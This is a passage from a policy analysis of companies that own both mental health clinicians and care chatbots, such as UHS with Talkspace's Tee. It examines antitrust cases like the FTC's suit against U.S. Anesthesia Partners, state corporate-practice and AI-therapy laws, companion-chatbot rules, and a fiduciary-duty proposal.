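Insurance weakens price competition. If an employer or insurer pays for Tee, as Talkspace hopes, a free rival no longer has a price advantage. Insurance also limits what people can do with independent advice. ChatGPT might suggest an excellent therapist, but a patient whose plan doesn't cover that therapist may have to pay the full fee instead of about $10 a session.

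Trying another chatbot is easy at first. Noshin and colleagues describe users who detected ChatGPT's flattery by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticized what ChatGPT had praised. Switching is harder after six months with a chatbot that remembers a user's history, because the user would have to explain everything again. People who are very unwell may also be less likely to compare chatbots. Competition may therefore influence how a chatbot edits a cover letter more than how it handles a crisis.

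The joint owner's biggest advantages are its clinicians and its records. With permission, it can combine what a user tells the chatbot with records of past treatment. A general chatbot depends on what the user chooses to share, and its developer has no chain of clinics to send them to.

This makes a general chatbot less convenient for arranging care, but potentially more useful as a second opinion. Its developer earns nothing extra when a user enters a hospital program, unless the hospital advertises in the chatbot. The developer may prefer that the user keep chatting, so its chatbot isn't neutral. But that bias runs against a fee-for-service owner's, and in the theory by Collina and colleagues, users benefit from this kind of difference.

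A second opinion is less useful if the patient has nowhere else to go. ChatGPT can tell someone that a UHS program seems unnecessary, or that a different kind of clinic would suit them better, but their town may not have one. In the nursing homes that Gandhi and colleagues studied, private equity owners raised spending on staff only in highly competitive markets. If care AI follows the same pattern, a joint owner's chatbot may give better advice in cities with many independent clinics than in towns with only one, even though people in both places can use the same rival chatbots.

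## What can antitrust law do about ownership of both?

US antitrust law can block or undo purchases that weaken competition, but it does not forbid a company from owning both clinicians and care AI. To win a case against a company that owns both, a plaintiff would usually have to show that the company had market power or was about to gain it. Market power is roughly the ability to charge more, or offer worse care, without losing too many customers. So antitrust law is more useful in a town with one clinic than in a city with fifty.

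The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce these laws. Health care is a priority for the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, ordered it in March 2026 to form a Healthcare Task Force, according to Cooley's *FTC, Requiring Divestitures, Approves Final Consent Decree in Ascension/AmSurg Deal* (2026). The cases below concern care provided by people, so applying them to care AI takes some inference.

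### Buying a rival, or a future one

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The government can challenge a deal before prices rise, but it must define a market, meaning a set of services and an area to which customers have few good alternatives, and show that the deal is likely to reduce competition there.

The simplest cases are mergers between direct rivals. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. If companies with shares of a and b merge, this index rises by 2ab. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 percent of the market.

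A roll-up can stay below that limit for several purchases. Suppose a chain has 20 percent of a city's therapy market and buys ten practices, each with 2 percent. The first three purchases raise the index by 80, 88 and 96 points. After the tenth, the chain has 40 percent of the market, and the index has risen by 1,160 points in total.

The agencies may not hear about these deals. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the agencies before completing a large deal and then wait, usually 30 days. Since February 2026, this has generally applied to deals worth more than $133.9 million. If the ten practices have different owners and cost $10 million each, the chain doesn't have to report any of the purchases. They can still violate Section 7, but the agencies have to find out about them some other way.

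The 2023 guidelines state that a pattern of acquisitions may violate Section 7. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2025), issued when Khan led the FTC, relied on that passage and described how companies had avoided review by growing through small deals. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected that Section 7 prohibits acquisitions, not patterns or strategies.

This disagreement matters most early in a roll-up. When a chain has made only three purchases, each may look harmless, and the main reason to worry is its plan to make seven more. Once the chain dominates a city, the government can point to what its purchases have done to prices. Guidelines don't bind courts, and the agencies can rewrite them. Ferguson told FTC staff in February 2025, after becoming chairman, that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

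Khan also hoped that a new notification form, which required more information about earlier acquisitions, would help the agencies spot roll-ups sooner. A federal court in Texas struck the form down in February 2026.

The guidelines also cover purchases of potential rivals. This matters for care AI because a chatbot that handles mild anxiety today may later compete with therapists for more serious cases. Potential competition is hard to prove. In 2023, a federal judge in California let Meta buy Within, the maker of a virtual reality fitness app, because the FTC had not shown a reasonable probability that Meta would otherwise have entered that market.

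All of this depends on a company buying something. When Talkspace developed Tee, it came to own both a therapy service and a therapy chatbot without buying a rival, so there was no merger to review. The same is true of UnitedHealth and Avery.

### Monopolies and shared directors

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolies that grow without a merger as well as those that companies buy. The plaintiff has to prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, not simply by offering something better. High prices alone are not illegal. Courts are often willing to infer monopoly power from a market share of around 70 percent, but rarely from a share below 50 percent.

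A company would seldom violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act by having its chatbot recommend only its own clinics. Companies generally have no duty to send customers to their competitors, and most companies that own both clinics and chatbots are far from being monopolies. The case would be stronger if a company owned most of the psychiatric beds in a region and made insurers use its chatbot as the only way to book a therapist. Rival clinics could then lose patients even if they offered better care.

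Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The agencies say an investment firm can violate the rule even by placing two different people on the two boards. This could matter for private equity firms with stakes in both a chain of clinics and an AI company.

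The rule exempts small overlaps, including those where either company's competing sales are less than 2 percent of its total sales. This exemption could cover much of care AI. Talkspace's revenue in the first half of 2026 works out to about $247 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the revenue of its new owner, UHS. If Talkspace were the only part of UHS that competed with an independent chatbot company, one person could legally sit on the boards of UHS and that company.

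### U.S. Anesthesia Partners

The FTC's case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) and the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe shows how these laws apply to a roll-up. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas sets out the allegations, which USAP denies.

Welsh Carson created USAP with several doctors in 2012. Brian Regan, a Welsh Carson partner, said the plan was to "consolidate practices with high market share in a few key ..." which would give USAP leverage over insurers. USAP first bought Houston's largest anesthesia practice, which had billed itself as 20 times the size of its nearest local competitor. Welsh Carson put $100 million towards the purchase, and lenders supplied the rest.

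USAP then bought three more practices in Houston, seven in Dallas, including the largest there, and others elsewhere in Texas. It acquired at least 15 in all. After each purchase, it raised the practice's rates to match its own, so insurers paid more for the same doctors.

Insurers normally resist high rates by threatening to drop a practice from their networks. That threat doesn't work if no other practice can staff the hospitals. USAP came to control nearly 70 percent of the market for commercially insured hospital anesthesia in Houston, a similar share in Dallas and over 52 percent in Austin. Its rates were double the Texas median, according to the complaint.

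The FTC also alleged that USAP made two kinds of agreements with competitors. Under one, USAP billed for independent anesthesiologists' work at its own higher rates. Under the other, it paid Envision Healthcare, a national company, $9 million to stay out of Dallas for five years.

The FTC sued USAP and Welsh Carson in September 2023, saying the scheme had cost Texans tens of millions of extra dollars each year. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the claims included monopolization in Houston and Dallas under Section 2 and illegal acquisitions in Houston, Dallas and Austin under Section 7. The FTC challenged the agreements with competitors under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

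In May 2024, Judge Kenneth Hoyt let the FTC's case against USAP continue. USAP argued that its purchases were long over, but Hoyt held that keeping illegally acquired practices can be a continuing violation. USAP also argued that the market should include anesthesia outside hospitals. At that stage, Hoyt accepted the FTC's answer that a patient who needs hospital care can't switch to an outpatient anesthesiologist at any price.

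The case never reached trial. In April 2026 the FTC announced an agreement in principle that it said would restore a competitive market. It kept the terms confidential while USAP negotiated the deals needed to carry out the agreement. The FTC's *Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026) says the term sheet is binding and will take 180 days to implement, and that the FTC can resume the case if USAP fails to deliver certain relief.

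The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas paused the case through November 18, 2026, in its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026), and required a progress report ten days before that date. Any final settlement needs a vote by the FTC's commissioners and the court's approval.

### Reaching the fund behind a roll-up

Hoyt dismissed Welsh Carson from the case in the same ruling. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to federal court only if a company "is violating, or is about to violate," the law. Welsh Carson originally owned 50.2 percent of USAP and chose its executives, but it sold about half its stake in 2017. By the time of the lawsuit, one of its funds held 23 percent and appointed two of the 14 directors.

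The FTC argued that Welsh Carson was still breaking the law by holding shares in USAP and receiving profits from it. Hoyt disagreed, holding that receiving profits from an earlier wrong is not a new violation and noting that the FTC had cited no case that held a minority investor liable in this way when it lacked control, "however hands-on" it had been. The FTC also pointed out that Welsh Carson could do the same thing again, but Hoyt held that this didn't show it was about to.

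This ruling was narrow. Hoyt gave no opinion on whether Welsh Carson had broken the law in earlier years, and the decision offers little protection to a fund that still controls the company. A legal analysis on Mondaq also stresses the timing of the 2017 sale. But private equity firms usually sell within about seven years, and the government can take longer than that to act. The FTC opened its investigation nine years after USAP's first purchase.

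The FTC could still bring a case about past conduct before its own administrative court, but in January 2025 it announced a settlement instead. Welsh Carson agreed to freeze its stake in USAP and reduce its board seats to one. It must also get approval for any future investment in anesthesia and give 30 days' notice of certain deals involving other hospital-based doctors. The FTC finalized the order later that year by a 3–0 vote.

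Private equity firms invest through many separate funds, and the FTC's complaint named seven Welsh Carson entities. Khan notes that the order also applies to any fund the firm forms in the future, so the firm can't avoid the terms by making its next purchase under a different name. She called this a blueprint for later orders. Ferguson supported the settlement too, but as ordinary law enforcement, and wrote that Welsh Carson's status as a private equity firm was irrelevant.

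The FTC's announced settlement terms do not require Welsh Carson to repay anything. Winning in Hoyt's court would not have led to repayment either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use Section 13(b) to recover money. A fund can therefore sell most of its stake at a high price and later accept limits on its future conduct, which may not deter it much.

Patients and employers can sue for damages, but time limits make old roll-ups hard to challenge. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) dismissed Welsh Carson from a class action but let the claims against USAP go ahead. Yetter Coleman (2025), the law firm that represented Welsh Carson, says the judge found the claims against its client too old. Another judge had dismissed similar claims against Welsh Carson in 2024.

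Plaintiffs also have trouble arguing that a fund conspired with its own company. U.S. Anesthesia Partners' *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that an investment firm and a company it owns can't legally conspire with each other, and says the court has already rejected the claim twice. That rule makes sense when the two act as one business. But a minority investor can benefit from the rule while also arguing, as Welsh Carson did successfully, that it isn't responsible for the company's conduct.

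Antitrust law can reach UHS and UnitedHealth more easily than it could reach Welsh Carson, because they own their subsidiaries outright and have no plan to sell them. The harder case would be a private equity firm that combined a chain of clinics with an AI company, changed how patients reached the clinics, and sold most of its shares before anyone investigated. The Welsh Carson order would not help much there, because its notice requirements cover anesthesia and other hospital-based doctors and would not require Welsh Carson to report buying a therapy chatbot.

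### Applying the tests to UHS and Talkspace

On March 9, 2026, UHS agreed to buy Talkspace for $835 million, far above the threshold for notifying the antitrust agencies. The agencies keep these filings confidential, so outsiders learn little unless there is a lawsuit or a settlement. Talkspace announced on May 29 that its stockholders had approved the sale and that the remaining conditions included state regulatory approvals. UHS completed the purchase in August. The agencies can let a deal close without explaining why, and they can still challenge it afterwards.

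UHS and Talkspace overlapped somewhat because both offered outpatient therapy, UHS mainly at its facilities and Talkspace online. If UHS had 6 percent of the outpatient therapy in a city and Talkspace had 4 percent, the merger would raise the concentration index there by only 48 points. Their shares may be similarly small in many cities because so many therapists work alone.

The result could be different if the FTC defined the market more narrowly. USAP's share of all anesthesia mattered less than its share of anesthesia in hospitals, because hospital patients had no alternative. The FTC could similarly limit the market to patients whose insurance covers only a few mental health providers. If UHS and Talkspace each had 20 percent of the care available to those patients, the index would rise by 800 points. But the FTC would first have to show that these patients could not reasonably go elsewhere.

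UHS might also have become a bigger rival to Talkspace if it hadn't bought the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), UHS had tried to expand its outpatient business but struggled to find enough therapists. The attempt shows that UHS wanted to enter the market on a larger scale, but its trouble with hiring makes it less likely that it would have succeeded alone. After the Meta decision, a court would probably want more evidence, such as a budget and a launch date for UHS's own online service.

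Tee is a different kind of potential rival because it could one day replace some of UHS's therapists. But the loss from the merger is smaller than it might seem, because Tee already belonged to Talkspace, which had thousands of therapists and its own reasons to protect therapy revenue. The purchase added UHS's outpatient programs and hospitals to the businesses that Tee's owner might want to protect.

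Tee also launched three months after the companies signed the agreement, so there was no record of it taking patients from anyone. A plaintiff would need internal documents showing that UHS saw the chatbot as a threat, similar to Regan's description of the plan for USAP, which the FTC used. In public, UHS has described Talkspace as a way to find more patients. Such documents might not be enough, because several other companies could also turn a chatbot into a rival to therapists, and the law gives less weight to the loss of one potential rival among many.

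Referrals raise the issue of foreclosure, which is when a company cuts off something its rivals need to compete, in this case patients. A court would ask whether UHS could do this, whether it would profit, and whether enough patients are at stake to weaken other providers.

UHS would probably profit by referring more of its own patients to Talkspace, so the most important question is how many patients other providers would lose. Suppose 10,000 people start therapy in a city each year, and 500 of them come from UHS hospitals. If half of those 500 already choose Talkspace or a UHS clinic and UHS sends the rest there too, other providers would lose 250 patients, or 2.5 percent of the total. In a small town where 100 people start therapy and 60 come from a UHS hospital, the same shift would take 30 percent of the town's new patients from other providers, which might be enough to close a clinic.

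The 2023 guidelines treat foreclosure as a particular concern when a company controls more than half of something its rivals depend on. UHS could control that much in a few towns without coming close nationally. Rival hospitals could also lose patients if Talkspace refers them to UHS, but this wouldn't matter much unless Talkspace supplied a large share of those hospitals' admissions.

On the public evidence, challenging the whole merger would have been difficult. Local foreclosure looks like the best argument against the merger. The FTC would need data on where therapists in particular towns get their patients, and whether they could replace any that UHS stopped sending.

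### Proving that the advice got worse

Antitrust law covers quality as well as price. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court listed lower quality as one kind of direct evidence of harm to competition. However, a plaintiff would have to prove both that an AI's advice got worse and that weaker competition was the reason.

In the earlier threshold example, competition lowered the capitated owner's threshold from 30 percent to about 18.5 percent. If the owner bought its rivals and raised the threshold back to 30 percent, users with a 25 percent chance of needing a clinician would no longer see one, at an average net loss of $100 each. With 10,000 such users a year, the annual loss would be $1 million. A court could treat this as a drop in quality caused by the merger.

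The fee-for-service owner handed over everyone with or without rivals, so an antitrust plaintiff couldn't blame its unneeded visits on a lack of competition.

A harder case is a fee-for-service chain that buys an independent chatbot. The purchase might lower the chatbot's threshold from 20 percent to zero because the new owner earns money from visits, not because it has gained market power. If users could easily switch to another chatbot, a court might decide that the purchase didn't harm competition.

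Free chatbots also make the market hard to define. The agencies often ask whether a single company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by 5 percent. Five percent of zero is zero, so they would have to ask about a small drop in quality instead. But the agencies can't learn much from patients' reactions to worse advice if patients don't notice that it has gotten worse.

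A company's own records could provide better evidence. If its tests showed that one version of a chatbot missed more people who needed care, and other records showed that managers rejected a safer version because they no longer feared losing users to a rival, both parts of the case would be much easier to prove. Investigators can demand such records, and without them might need a study as large as the one on deaths in nursing homes.

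### What a court could order

Divestiture, which requires a company to sell part of its business, works well when the problem is an overlap between rivals. Cooley reports that an FTC order finalized in August 2026 lets the hospital system Ascension buy the surgery center company AmSurg for $3.9 billion but requires divestitures. The agencies could similarly make a therapy chain sell its clinics in a city where it had bought most of its competitors.

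Selling the AI would be more complicated. The buyer might need clinicians to review risky conversations, and a court order can't easily remove what the model has learned from the seller's patient records. Separation could also make it harder for patients to get from the chatbot to a clinician.

In the threshold example's invented figures, a fee-for-service joint owner hands over everyone, and 90 percent of them attend the visit. A separate AI company hands over only people with more than a 20 percent chance of needing a clinician, and 60 percent of them attend.

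| Users' chances of needing a clinician | Net benefit per 1,000 users, joint owner | Net benefit per 1,000 users, separate AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent | $315,000 | $216,000 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 30 percent | $0 | $20,000 |

If many users need care, an easy handover from the chatbot to the care provider does more good than avoiding unneeded visits. Splitting the company helps when few users need care, because the unneeded visits under a joint owner then cancel out the benefits of the useful ones. A court would therefore need to know how many of a chatbot's users need care before deciding whether separation would benefit them. It would also need to make sure that both companies remained responsible for patients lost in the handover.

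Requiring notice of future deals is less drastic. An order like the one against Welsh Carson could require a joint owner to report every purchase of a clinic or care AI company, whatever the price. This would give the agencies a chance to stop a roll-up early, but it wouldn't change how an existing chatbot behaves.

A court could also order a company to share data if its control of patient records kept rivals from developing good AI. But therapy records are risky to share with competitors because they are so hard to anonymize. Letting users move their own chat history to another service would be safer, and would also make it easier for them to leave a chatbot that had a lot of information about them.

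The government may struggle to convince a court that a company will misuse data. In 2022, a federal judge let UnitedHealth buy the technology company Change Healthcare on the condition that it sell a claims software business. The judge rejected the Justice Department's argument that UnitedHealth would use Change's data to gain an advantage over rival insurers, partly because UnitedHealth had rules separating its businesses and reasons to protect its customers' trust.

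Referral neutrality would address steering most directly. The owner could keep its clinics and its chatbot, but the chatbot would have to recommend outside clinics on the same terms as the owner's. Antitrust settlements already restrict conduct in other ways. *OhioHealth settles antitrust suit with the DOJ* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that OhioHealth, a nonprofit hospital system that denies wrongdoing, agreed to void certain terms in its contracts with insurers and not seek them again.

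Contracts are much easier to check than a chatbot. A monitor can read a contract once, but a company can change its AI every week, so the monitor would have to keep testing whether the chatbot favors whichever clinic its instructions label as the owner's. The order would also need to define a suitable clinic, because the chatbot could otherwise favor the owner's therapists by ranking everyone on a measure where those therapists do well, such as how soon they can see a new patient.

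### The Break Up Big Medicine Act

Congress could ban some kinds of joint ownership without requiring proof of market power. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Break Up Big Medicine Act in February 2026. It would stop a company from owning both a medical provider and either an insurer or a pharmacy benefit manager, which runs drug coverage for insurers and employers. It would also stop drug and device wholesalers from owning medical providers. The ban would also cover management services organizations (MSOs), so investors could not avoid it by keeping doctors as the formal owners.

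Supporters of a ban on common ownership argue that regulators can't manage these companies' conflicts of interest one transaction at a time. An insurer, for example, has reasons to send patients to its own clinics and to overpay those clinics. A ban would remove the conflict without a long argument over market shares. The case against USAP had produced 91 major filings by May 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Federal Trade Commission v. U.S. Anesthesia Partners, Inc. et al*.

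The main objection is that a ban would also break up systems that work well. Kaiser Permanente, for example, combines a nonprofit insurer with its own hospitals and with medical groups that work almost entirely for its members. Such a system can spend on prevention and benefit later when fewer patients need the hospital. Kaiser's doctors belong to legally separate groups, so how much of Kaiser a ban covered would depend on how it defined ownership and control. An exemption for nonprofits might protect Kaiser, but it would also protect nonprofit systems that overcharge or steer patients.

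The bill has not become law. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

Even if it passed, the ban would miss many companies that own both care providers and AI, because it would apply only to those that also own an insurer, a pharmacy benefit manager or a wholesaler. A private equity firm that owned only a chain of clinics and a chatbot company, for example, could keep both. UHS has owned a small insurer, Prominence Health Plan in Nevada, so the ban could apply to it, but UHS could comply by selling the insurer and keeping its hospitals, Talkspace and Tee.

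UnitedHealth would have to separate its insurer from Optum's clinics. If Avery stayed with the insurer, it would no longer have a sister company's clinics to favor, but its owner would still save money whenever a member went without care.

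## Which other rules limit an owner's influence on care AI?

Antitrust law does little to limit a company that owns both clinics and a chatbot if it faces plenty of competition. Other rules apply whatever the company's market share. Some stop investors from making doctors' decisions, and others restrict what a chatbot may do or who may buy its users' conversations. Outside emergencies such as suicide risk, though, these rules rarely cover when the AI hands someone over to a clinician or whose clinic it recommends, which are the two decisions that matter most to an owner of both businesses.

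### Investors and clinical judgment

Most US states restrict the corporate practice of medicine. In these states, a company without a medical license may not control doctors' clinical decisions and often may not employ doctors. Investors therefore often work through management services organizations (MSOs).

California tightened its limits on investors in October 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgment of physicians and dentists. An investor may not decide which tests a condition calls for, whether a patient needs a referral, or how many patients a doctor sees. Contracts that give an investor these powers are void, as are clauses that stop doctors from criticizing the investor's "revenue-increasing strategies."

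SB 351 may change less than it seems to. Weintraub's *California's SB 351 Becomes Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis, predicts "business as usual" for investors because the law doesn't widen the existing ban. Under its terms, only the state attorney general can enforce it, and it sets no fines. It covers only medical and dental practices, as Foley & Lardner's *California SB 351 Signed* points out, so it leaves out a practice made up of psychologists or counselors.

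Oregon's 2025 law, SB 951, applies to MSOs whoever owns them, so it can affect insurers as well as private equity firms. It took effect in January 2026 for new arrangements, and older ones have until January 2029 to comply, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025), which amended the law, lets doctors and their practices sue an MSO for losses and punitive damages.

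Vermont followed in June 2026. VTDigger reports that the original bill would have kept private equity and hedge funds out of the state's health care. The final version, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to clinical decision making* (2026), lets them invest but bars them from making clinical decisions.

| Law | Owners it binds | Rule closest to an escalation threshold | Important gap for mental health AI |
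|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 351 | Private equity groups, hedge funds | No interfering with a doctor's decision to refer | Omits psychologists and counselors |
| Oregon SB 951 | MSOs | No final say over "clinical standards or policies" | Exempts MSOs that serve only certified behavioral health providers |
| Vermont Act 133 | Private equity groups, hedge funds | No setting of "clinical standards or policies" | Omits insurers and hospital companies |

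UHS and UnitedHealth are not private equity groups, so the California and Vermont laws would do little to limit their influence on Talkspace or Optum. SB 351 also exempts hospital systems and the companies they control.

California has been enforcing its older rules too. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) describes a $4.5 million settlement with Carbon Health, whose MSO had authority over clinicians' hiring, firing and pay, and required the medical practices to borrow from it at above-market interest rates. In another settlement, Aspen Dental agreed to stop charging dental practices fees based on their revenue. The type of fee could matter for AI because an MSO that takes a share of revenue earns more each time a chatbot books a visit, while one that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra until it renegotiates.

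### Does this protect the escalation threshold?

Suppose a group of psychiatrists uses a chatbot to support patients between visits. The chatbot escalates a patient to a psychiatrist when the chance that the patient needs one reaches 10 percent, and the MSO that supplies it raises that threshold to 30 percent. The chatbot will no longer escalate a patient with a 20 percent chance. The psychiatrists could argue in Oregon or Vermont that the MSO or its investors had set a clinical policy, and in California that an investor had taken over the decision to refer.

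The argument is much weaker for an app like Talkspace's Tee, which a company sells directly to the public. The laws protect clinicians' decisions, but the owner has set up the app so that if the chatbot keeps a user, no clinician has made a decision the owner could interfere with.

An owner could also comply only on paper. Vermont lets investors advise on clinical standards if a licensed provider makes the final decision and the investors don't control it in practice. But a medical director might approve whatever threshold the owner proposed, especially if the owner could replace her.

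California's attorney general addressed that kind of pressure in a March 2026 court brief, arguing, according to DLA Piper, that an MSO with the right to replace a practice's physician-owner controls the practice even if it never uses that right. By the same reasoning, an MSO that can rewrite a chatbot's instructions whenever it likes already has some control over referrals. The case was still before an appeals court in July, and the brief doesn't bind the judges.

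With many exceptions, the Stark Law, a federal self-referral law, prohibits doctors from referring Medicare patients for hospital care and certain other services to businesses in which they have a financial interest. It applies to referrals by doctors, so a chatbot's recommendation probably falls outside it unless a doctor signs off.

### State review of deals

States are also reviewing more health care deals. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* (2026) counts nine laws in six states that expanded oversight of private equity in health care in 2026, though legislators narrowed or abandoned many of the strongest proposals.

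Several of the new rules cover control as well as ownership. *Legislative Roundup* (Burleson, Knapp and Watts, 2026) reports that Washington now reviews management agreements that shift control without a sale. In Maine, private equity firms, hedge funds and management services organizations (MSOs) need approval to take majority ownership or operational control of a provider. Delaware has stopped for-profit and private equity purchases of hospitals until July 2028. In California, draft rules would require notice when an investor takes a stake of 5 percent or gains the power to veto operating decisions, according to *Beyond Hospital Pre-Merger Notice* (Pennic, 2026).

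These reviews could catch small purchases that federal merger law misses. A state with the power to impose conditions could also require a buyer to keep its chatbot's recommendations neutral. But a review happens only once, so it wouldn't catch later changes to the chatbot. Like federal merger law, it also doesn't cover a chatbot that a company develops itself.

Investors may also avoid some oversight by choosing other structures. Halleman (2026), in *Private equity may skirt oversight with nonprofit healthcare joint ventures*, reports that private equity firms are expanding through partnerships with nonprofits. Vollers (2026), in *As states tighten oversight, private equity’s healthcare deals decline*, found that the number of private equity deals had fallen and their value in the first half of 2026 was lower than a year earlier. Tighter oversight may have contributed to the decline, but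 so may interest rates and prices.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 and restricted the AI itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to ensure that licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) reports that the act prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

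Ruder (2026) reports in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* that seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026. They include Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

A ban like this most affects companies that openly offer therapy. People in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression, and a developer can describe its product as wellness support. The Illinois law also permits AI to schedule appointments, so a chatbot that never discusses a user's feelings could still steer the user to its owner's therapists when it books a session.

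Opponents of bans think that bans leave people without care. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would instead regulate AI care as the practice of medicine. The institute argues in the bill's supporting text that patients will use AI anyway and that waiting times and provider shortages already cause harm. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, covers AI that performs clinical tasks for a particular patient, and its definition of fully autonomous AI includes triage.

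Treating triage as medical practice would close part of the gap in the corporate-practice laws, because a chatbot's decision to keep a user would then be a medical decision. A regulator would still have to define a good decision. Utah has done some of this for prescription renewals by listing the drugs its AI pilot covers and the cases a human must handle, but such a list would be much harder to write for a conversation about loneliness.

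### Companion chatbots

Other state laws apply to companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that these laws mostly deal with telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York are in force, and nine more take effect in 2027.

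California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

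Tee remembers earlier conversations and offers emotional support, so it may count as a companion chatbot under SB 243, although Talkspace sells it only to adults. Even if it does, the law would cover a suicidal user but not someone with moderate depression who should see a therapist. The law also wouldn't stop a hospital company from listing its own emergency program next to the crisis line.

The number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 5,000 could have a cautious chatbot, many users, or users who are unusually ill. Regulators would also need to know how many users in crisis the chatbot failed to refer.

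An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against features that encourage more use, such as unpredictable rewards. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. New York goes further for children by banning "unsafe" chatbot behavior, according to the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Adults, who are the customers for most paid therapy apps, get less protection.

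More rules may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced in 2026.

### Federal agencies and the attempt to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and six months later some states were regulating AI even more, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the three main proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place. Corporate-practice laws are probably safer from federal challenge than AI laws, because states have regulated the medical profession for more than a century.

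The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct without proving market power. In 2023, it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised privacy and then shared health data with advertisers. A joint owner that called its chatbot's recommendations independent while favoring its own clinics could face a similar case, though the case would be harder to make against an owner that promised nothing.

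In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and test for harm, especially to children. These are the right questions for care AI too, but the FTC did not send them to any hospital company or insurer. Such an inquiry does not have to lead to a lawsuit or even a report. The FTC took almost four years to publish its findings from a similar study of social media, and it does not appear to have published any on companion chatbots yet.

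The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, but not software that gives the same advice to patients. The FDA mostly does not regulate low-risk wellness products, and it loosened its guidance on them in January 2026. Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot therefore depends heavily on what its maker claims. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression needs FDA review, while one marketed as a private place to talk may not.

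The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health when one of its advisory committees discussed the technology in November 2025. Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, sees recent state action against "doctor" chatbots as a sign of a growing gap in federal oversight. FDA review would help establish whether a chatbot is safe and effective for its stated purpose, but it would not normally cover which company's therapist the chatbot recommends.

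### A duty of loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company that tunes its chatbot to keep users coming back may wrong them even if nobody can show that any of them came to harm. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision.

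In Lange's view, many developers are in a similar position. They control how an assistant behaves, and users can't check what it is tuned for but come to rely on it over weeks or months. The relationship becomes fiduciary because the company designs the assistant to appear to act for the user, which invites that reliance.

Lange sees no problem with tuning an assistant on signs that users benefit. User satisfaction is a less reliable measure, and a company acts disloyally if it knows the measure is misleading but keeps using it to protect engagement. Tuning on retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start.

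A company must remove such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train and test the AI. If neither works, it must stop the activity. The duty falls on whoever makes the decision, so a therapy company that sets the escalation threshold would be responsible for it even if OpenAI supplied the model.

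Lange writes about engagement, but the argument also applies to referrals. A joint owner could let clinicians on fixed salaries set the threshold for referral, and could keep booking figures from the people who choose between versions of the chatbot.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that hurts users. A law could settle which duty comes first, since directors may not break the law to raise profits. But Lange mainly proposes changes to how developers organize themselves, and without a law requiring those changes, directors could drop them when they became expensive.

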